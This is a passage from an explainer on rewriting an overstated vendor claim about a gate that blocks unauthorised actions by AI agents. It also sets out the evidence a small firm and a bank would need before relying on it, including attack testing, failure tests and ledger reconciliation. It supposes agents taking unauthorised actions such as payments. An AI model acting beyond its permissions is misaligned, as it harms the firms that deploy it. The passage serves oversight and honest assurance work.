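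> In our own test, the gate blocked 297 of 300 unauthorised actions (95% interval: 97.1% to 99.7%). In a two-month pilot at one company, it flagged 12 of 40,000 actions. We have not yet checked the other actions for any it should have flagged. Our company's AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate does not cover how well the gate blocks actions.

The revised claim omits "production-validated" because nobody measured whether the gate works in real use. It now uses "certified" to describe the company's management system, and it replaces the 99% with a count from one test. If the vendor wants something shorter for an advertisement, "Blocked 297 of 300 unauthorised actions in our own test" is accurate and fairly impressive.

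Whether this evidence is enough depends on the buyer. For example, a small company might use an agent to book meeting rooms and file internal notes. If the gate missed 200 unauthorised actions in two months and each took ten minutes to undo, the company would spend about 33 hours undoing them. It should ask for the full test report and for notice of updates, run the gate in silent mode for a week or two, and read a few hundred unflagged actions. It doesn't need an outside attack team or a controlled comparison, and it can ignore the certificate.

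If the gate missed 200 payments of 10,000 dollars each, the bank would lose 2 million dollars. The bank should require an assurance case that starts from the bank's own list of hazards, and pay an outsider to argue against it. Skilled attackers should test the gate as installed at the bank and report how long they needed to get past it. The bank should also crash the gate on purpose to see whether payments are held while it is down. It should begin with a low payment limit and match every payment in its ledger to an authorisation, which finds payments the gate missed far more reliably than sampling. Before raising the limit, it should write down what would make it withdraw the gate. It should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the model, the rules or the agent's permissions. If the vendor also promises lower losses, the bank needs to compare losses on payments that go through the gate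 with losses on payments that don't.
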